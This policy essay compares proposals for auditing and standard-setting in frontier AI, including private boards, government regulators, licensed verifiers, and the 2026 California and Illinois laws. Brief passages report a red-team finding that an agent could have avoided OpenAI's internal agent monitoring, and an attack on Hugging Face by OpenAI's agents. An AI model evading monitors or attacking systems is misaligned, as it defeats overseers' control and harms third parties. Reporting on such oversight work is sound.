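Academics had proposed separate boards for AI auditing before the developers took up the subject. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make algorithm developers accountable, and that more depended on how governments designed the system around the auditors. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues argued that publishing more and more auditing standards could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and soon out of date. They proposed a permanent board that would keep revising both the standards and the audit methods.

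Gadinis wants a board of this kind, together with a corps of independent auditors. He starts from the procedures companies already have. Microsoft, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and through that review once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. The non-profit tester METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four developers. In his view, the industry still lacks someone independent to check that each company followed its procedures, and a written standard to check them against.

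He prefers a private board to an agency because the president can now dismiss the heads of nearly every federal agency. His model is the international accounting board, whose standards regulators can't rewrite.

This arrangement protects a standard's text better than its enforcement. FASB relies on the SEC for enforcement, and a president can influence the SEC. Similarly, a private AI board could publish a strict standard and an auditor could find that a developer had ignored it, but a federal agency could still decline to act. The public would at least know about the failure, which it would not if the benchmark were secret.

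The EU's AI Act takes its harmonised standards and conformity assessments from European product law, which used them for toys and machinery long before AI developers had review committees. Gadinis's claim that the Act copied the companies' own system "almost intact" therefore gives the companies too much credit.

His design also needs a standard that specifies the test. If the standard required developers only to follow their own testing plans, the auditors could only check whether they did.

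### Keeping industry money away from the specifications

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen (formerly the NSA's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work, but they would divide it into three parts with separate budgets. The first would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. The second would provide shared testing infrastructure, funded by industry and built by an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. The third would evaluate the models.

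This arrangement makes good use of the developers' money, since every evaluator needs computing time and software, and both are expensive. It also keeps the developers from defining safety. However, the software's settings can affect the results too. For example, if the shared software stops a model after 50 actions on each hacking task because longer runs cost more, a model that needs 80 actions to break into a network will fail every time, even if the specification never mentions a limit. The specification therefore has to cover these settings, or the developers who pay for the software could change the results without changing the standard.

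Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also raise two problems that FINRA never had. First, a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took over its work for that reason, the public would learn little from it. Second, foreign governments may not accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. Separate funding for the specifications would help with this, though allies might still want seats on the board.

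### Government as the standard setter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Axios compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Altman prefers an American-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify companies and countries, and use access to models and markets as leverage.

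People would still argue over private standards under an agency like the FAA. RTCA, a private non-profit whose committees include manufacturers, helped write the main standard for aircraft software, and the FAA accepts that standard as one way to show that the software is safe. The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, a practice that congressional investigators criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Amodei's agency would have the clearest power to stop a release, but it would still have to decide whose tests to use and whose staff should run them.

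*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed plan for a government standard setter. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. ARI acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, but a developer can't lower the amount it used by having its model do badly on a test.

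Each developer would publish a safety framework, and the regulator would set minimum standards for all of them. ARI distinguishes compliance checks from adequacy checks. If a framework promises ten attempts at each task and extra safeguards above a 25% threshold, a compliance check determines whether the developer did both, while an adequacy check determines whether ten attempts and a 25% threshold are good enough. Private verifiers could eventually check compliance, but ARI would always leave adequacy to the government because it is a policy decision.

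Government examiners would conduct all examinations at first. If the regulator certified that enough qualified private verifiers existed for a particular risk, each developer would face two examinations on that risk, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer chose. In a final phase, two verifiers would examine each risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government, which would still conduct some examinations itself. With five categories of risk, there would be ten private examinations in each cycle. If two examinations of the same risk produced markedly different results, the difference would prompt a review. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer.

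This resembles the back-checks that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, with the second examiner repeating the measurement. The second check would work less well if both verifiers used the same flawed method, because their results would agree despite the flaw.

The government could also stop development or deployment in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Passing every examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

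ARI's plan requires a stable government body with expert staff, and recent experience is not encouraging. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. ARI's main safeguard is a rule that new standards may not give the public a smaller safety margin than the old ones. This rule would make it harder for a president to weaken standards quickly, but a regulator could still quietly lower the margin by changing the hidden tasks.

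### Bills and a voluntary accord

Members of Congress have mostly argued about who should test AI and whether federal law should override state law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. According to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026), the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

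In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report, said in mid-September that the senators had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles in which she also looked to a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

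In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and compulsory audits by independent auditors. These demands leave less room than Hassabis's proposal for a body run partly by industry, though a private board with no industry members might still satisfy some signatories.

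The White House chose a lighter arrangement, a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. Each company would set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text allows that Congress might later write these steps into law.

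Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. One of its four leaders, Jay Clayton, once chaired the SEC and so knows FINRA well. But the force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have anything to audit against, and they will then be checking each company against standards it set itself.

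| Design | Who writes the standards | Who tests or checks | Who pays | Who appoints the decision-makers | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB, for comparison | Its board | Audit firms | Mostly a compulsory levy | Its foundation's trustees | Not FASB; the SEC enforces |
| FINRA, for comparison | Its board and staff, with SEC approval | Its own examiners | Member firms | Firms elect some governors and the board appoints most others | FINRA can expel a firm, subject to SEC review |
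| June 2026 order | Agencies led by the NSA, in secret | The government | The government | The president | Nobody, under the order |
| Hassabis | The Standards Body | The same body, with federal agencies | Mostly industry | Not specified | The Standards Body, once passing becomes compulsory |
| Gadinis | A private board | Independent auditors | A foundation, on the accounting model | A foundation, with a veto for regulators, on the same model | Not the board; a public authority would have to act |
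| ARI | The government | The government, later with private verifiers | The government, plus developers' fees through a public fund | The administration; it also accredits verifiers | The government, with court review |
| September 2026 accord | Each company | An internal team and an outside auditor | Each company | Each company | Only the company, under the accord |

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

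A standards body will need to know what goes wrong inside AI companies, and much of that evidence comes from evaluators whom the companies choose to admit. In July the Council on Foreign Relations article described developers granting access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Two developers have since accepted closer scrutiny.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position, because bank examiners can demand documents by law, while METR's access depends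 on an agreement with Anthropic. METR can also publish its findings, which bank examiners normally keep confidential.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

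Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, and METR still published its conclusion. But a board writing a rule for measuring such a speed-up would not have seen much of the evidence behind that conclusion.

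Inside access can also reveal problems that no test of a finished model would find. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided it. When the testing began, the system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. Someone drafting a standard would know from this report to ask which training runs a developer monitors, but probably wouldn't think to ask after seeing only benchmark scores.

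ARI proposes confidential quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. These would give a regulator some of this information without relying on a company's goodwill, but they would not replace people who can run their own tests. A law could give qualified evaluators a right to examine models on the developer's premises, so that no copy has to leave the building. It could also let the regulator, instead of the developer, settle disputes over redactions, and allow the people who draft the standard to read the full report under a duty of confidentiality.

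## Licensing several competing private bodies

A single standards body applies the same tests to every developer, so one bad test or a captured board affects every model the body covers. A government can instead decide what result it wants, license several private bodies and let each developer choose among them. California enacted a weak version of this approach in September 2026.

### Regulatory markets, step by step

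Hadfield and Clark set out the theory in 2023, when Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI. They wanted to avoid the "democratic deficit" of industry standards bodies without relying on governments to write detailed AI rules, because they think governments lack the technical knowledge. Under their plan, governments would choose the goal, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to reach it.

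The process starts with an outcome target, which could be a number, such as the share of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve the target. The law requires every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but each company chooses which one. That regulator can write rules, monitor the company and penalise it. It can also develop new tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. The government keeps checking the results, and a regulator whose clients miss the target can lose its licence.

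For frontier AI, a government might require that at most 1 in 100 attempts to get hacking help from a released model succeed. One private regulator might make developers check their customers' identities, while another might rely on software that blocks suspicious conversations. If five times as many attackers got past the software as got past the identity checks, the government could see that in the results without having known in advance which method was better.

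In England and Wales, a firm that handles house sales can already choose between the solicitors' regulator and a separate regulator for conveyancers, and a public board supervises both. Hadfield and Clark expect private AI regulators to work across borders, with a licence from each government. A country with unusual targets might have to subsidise a regulator to meet them. Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

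### Protection from lawsuits in return for joining

Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy regulation. Later American proposals would make joining voluntary and offer legal protection to developers that joined. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed one such system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a public body would license private organisations to publish safety standards and audit participating developers. If a customer misused a certified developer's model, the victims could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Reckless or deceitful developers would lose this protection, and a private body that ignored its clients' violations could lose its licence.

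Fathom, an American AI policy organisation, made a similar proposal for multistakeholder regulatory organizations. According to Freedman, in *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, states would license these bodies to certify developers, who would then get "legal clarity" in negligence cases over personal injury and property damage. Fathom chose tort law partly because every state has it, so one state's definition of reasonable care could influence the others.

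Freedman cites the American railroads, which created time zones in 1883, before the federal government wrote them into law in 1918. But each railroad gained when the others used the same time, because passengers missed fewer trains and fewer trains collided. AI developers can save money by choosing a laxer safety test, an incentive the railroads did not have when they set time zones.

Protection from lawsuits can make lax tests more attractive to developers. Suppose a certificate from either of two licensed bodies protects a developer from $100 million in expected lawsuit costs. One body requires safeguards that cost $30 million, and the other requires only $5 million worth. The developer saves $25 million by choosing the second body, and the people harmed by the weaker safeguards can't sue.

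### What California enacted

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney wrote. Successive versions of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers less and less protection. An early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next gave them only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Legislators later removed the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

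Either side can therefore use the audit as evidence. Developers have less reason to hire a verifier than under Ball's proposal, but also less reason to choose a lenient one, because a lawyer for someone harmed by the model can tell the jury how weak the audit was.

Legislators also dropped the plan for a shared standard. The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for all auditors to apply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A "minimum compliance" tier would have covered the requirements of state law, and an "advanced safety" tier emerging best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, and that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advice or regulation. The law Governor Gavin Newsom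 signed on 9 September does not create a commission.

Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), along with procedures for suspending or removing them. An IVO is an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the metrics to use. Each applicant submits the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. One applicant could propose giving an AI system ten attempts at every hacking task and another could propose only one, and the law doesn't require the agency to choose between these methods.

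The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Its criteria cover a verifier's competence and independence but don't limit how dangerous a model may be. Developers don't have to hire an independent verification organization. California adopted Hadfield and Clark's licence but not their outcome target or their requirement that developers buy the services of a licensed body.

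An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result. Its operations and management must also be independent of that company. Each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the originals for five years. Under these rules, a developer can still hire a different IVO after an unfavorable result.

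Free computing time is a harder case. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. California's agency could treat a gift of that size as operational dependence. If it did, small verifiers might be unable to afford such investigations.

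### The auditor registry

The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both laws define this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore complete one by checking a developer's testing procedure, without testing the model.

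Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available, and tell the agency which ones they use, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). No widely recognized standard yet specifies how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so auditors will have to make many of the testing choices themselves. Their reports must at least describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access.

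Auditors may not review their own work, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the past 12 months can't take part. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

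Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board. This should make it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the market.

Neither law requires anyone to undergo an audit, but other laws do. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. Such laws may create more work for registered auditors than frontier developers do.

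OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California legislation, according to Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which cites Politico. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI named the assessment and auditor bills among four that it supported. Supporting the bills committed the developers to little, since they can ignore the IVOs if they wish.

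The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It objected that California would create its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This objection was stronger against the July bill, which would have had the state write safety standards. The final law requires the agency to align with existing frameworks where practicable. Still, Connecticut and Virginia already have similar systems, according to WilmerHale, and a verifier might eventually need separate approval from many states.

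### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The law requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year to check their compliance. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

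According to the California committee's analysis, the Illinois bill requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, generally accepted auditing standards cover how auditors work, while separate standards cover what a company's accounts must show. AI has no generally accepted standards of either kind.

An Illinois auditor could borrow its procedures from accountants' attestation standards, which cover reports on subjects other than financial statements. But it could judge the developer only against the statute and the developer's own framework, even if that framework promises only weak tests.

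The attestation standards would help a little, because they require criteria that are measurable and complete enough for the purpose. An accountant could refuse to give an opinion on a promise to test "appropriately". But the developer could satisfy the accountant with a precise yet weak promise, such as one attempt at each task.

Illinois auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain material departures from the law and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the reports, and developers must publish summaries. The Illinois law has no licensing system like California's. A developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit. But California's criteria are not due until the start of 2028, so the first Illinois auditors may begin work before California has designated any IVOs.

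The bipartisan federal draft from June 2026 would have a federal centre license IVOs to carry out twice-yearly audits. The IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the developers disagree about the Massachusetts proposal.

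| Design | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the tests | Must developers take part? | What can happen to a lax private body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | The government | Each licensed regulator | Yes | It can lose its licence |
| Ball | Each licensed body | Each licensed body | No, but joining brings protection from some lawsuits | It can lose its licence |
| SB 813, as enacted | No common goal | Each IVO | No | The agency can suspend or remove it |
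| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within the statute | The developer | Yes, every year | It has no licence to lose |
| Federal draft | The developer, subject to an IVO's view of adequacy | The developer, subject to the same check | Yes, twice a year | The federal centre can suspend or revoke its licence |
| Accounting, for comparison | FASB, under the SEC | The auditor, under the PCAOB's standards | Yes, for listed companies | The PCAOB can fine or bar an audit firm |

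### Will developers choose the most lenient body?

Credit rating agencies are a fairly close precedent. The SEC recognized several agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Each agency used its own methods, and the companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s, partly through mergers.

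Fitch gained more business in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries and years, controlling for companies' financial condition. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there.

Becker and Milbourn also examined the ratings' quality, because higher ratings could have meant that the companies had become safer. Where Fitch had gained market share, ratings corresponded less closely to the interest investors demanded on the bonds and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Both results suggest that competition made the ratings less informative.

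Fitch did not enter industries at random, however. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. In at least one market, competition has made ratings stricter. In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips reported that when S&P began rating insurers, it required stronger finances for a similar rating than A.M. Best, which had dominated the business. Strong insurers sought S&P's rating because it set them apart from weaker ones.

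An AI developer might also choose a strict verifier to impress customers. A bank worried about leaks of its own data could pay more for a model that has passed a hard test. But if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the patients are probably not the developer's customers, and they had no say in who tested it.

The small number of developers makes the problem worse, as it also does when developers fund a standard setter. If three licensed bodies serve five leading developers, a body with two equal clients loses half its income when one leaves. A rating agency with thousands of clients risks a smaller share of its income by offending one.

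### What the government would have to measure

Supporters of regulatory markets reply that a lenient body would lose its licence when its clients missed the outcome target. This is a good answer where failures are common enough to count. Suppose two private regulators each supervise banks that process 10 million payments a year. If one group of banks approves 100 fraudulent payments and the other 200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the government can demand an explanation.

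Catastrophes are too rare for a government to compare licensed bodies by how many their clients cause. Suppose one body's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, there is about a 74% chance that neither group will cause one in ten years. Both bodies would then have perfect records, although one allowed twice the risk.

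The regulator would therefore have to measure something that happens more often and is connected to the danger. Officials could pose as ordinary customers and try to get past the safeguards of randomly chosen certified models. If the target allowed 1% of attempts to succeed and 60 out of 1,000 did, that would be strong evidence against the body that certified the model. Officials could also repeat a sample of the body's capability tests, as staff did with auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat. Incident reports would be less reliable, because a body that looks for problems less carefully will find fewer of them.

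Such checks must use the same method for every body, or officials can't tell which one is more lenient. The government therefore needs a common evaluation standard, even if it lets private regulators choose how to meet the target. It also needs people who can run the tests. Measuring results may take less expertise than writing detailed rules, but Hadfield and Clark assume that governments are short of that expertise.

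A threat to withdraw a licence must also be credible. European makers of medical devices choose among private "notified bodies" that national governments designate. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with faults like those of a recalled product, and found a notified body willing to approve it. The EU then introduced joint inspections of these bodies, and some had to stop issuing new certificates until they fixed their failings. Europe had dozens of notified bodies, so manufacturers could use others.

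If three bodies certify five leading developers, withdrawing one body's licence could leave two developers without a certificate. American prosecutors faced a similar difficulty in 2005. The audit firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed after its indictment in 2002, leaving four large firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to a $456 million settlement that let it avoid a conviction. An AI law could make withdrawal less disruptive by giving the body's clients a few months to move to another body while the government supervises them directly.

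### One standard and competing auditors

Accounting limits competition to the auditing: a listed American company can choose its audit firm, but not the accounting rules that the firm applies.

Auditors can still apply a shared standard leniently. In New York State, private garages test cars against the same legal emission limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Garages that failed a car were more likely to lose its owner as a customer. AI developers could similarly look for an auditor that accepted weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities, even if the standard fixed the number of attempts.

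A shared standard makes lenient testing easier to detect. If two testers use the same tasks and allow the same number of attempts, the government can repeat part of their work and compare the scores. If each tester uses its own method, a low score may mean that the model is safe, that the tester was careless or that the tasks were harder.

If every licensed body runs the same tests, they may all miss the same danger. A common set of hacking tasks, for example, could leave out a new kind of attack that a body designing its own tests would have tried. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every body to run the common tests and report the results in the same form, while encouraging each to add tests of its own. If one body found a way around safeguards that the common tests had missed, the standard setter could add a test for it to the next edition of the common set.

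California's July bill would have allowed something close to this by letting independent experts submit advanced safety standards to the commission. The agency may still be able to include a common test in its criteria for designating IVOs, but someone would first have to write the test, and the law doesn't assign that job to anyone.
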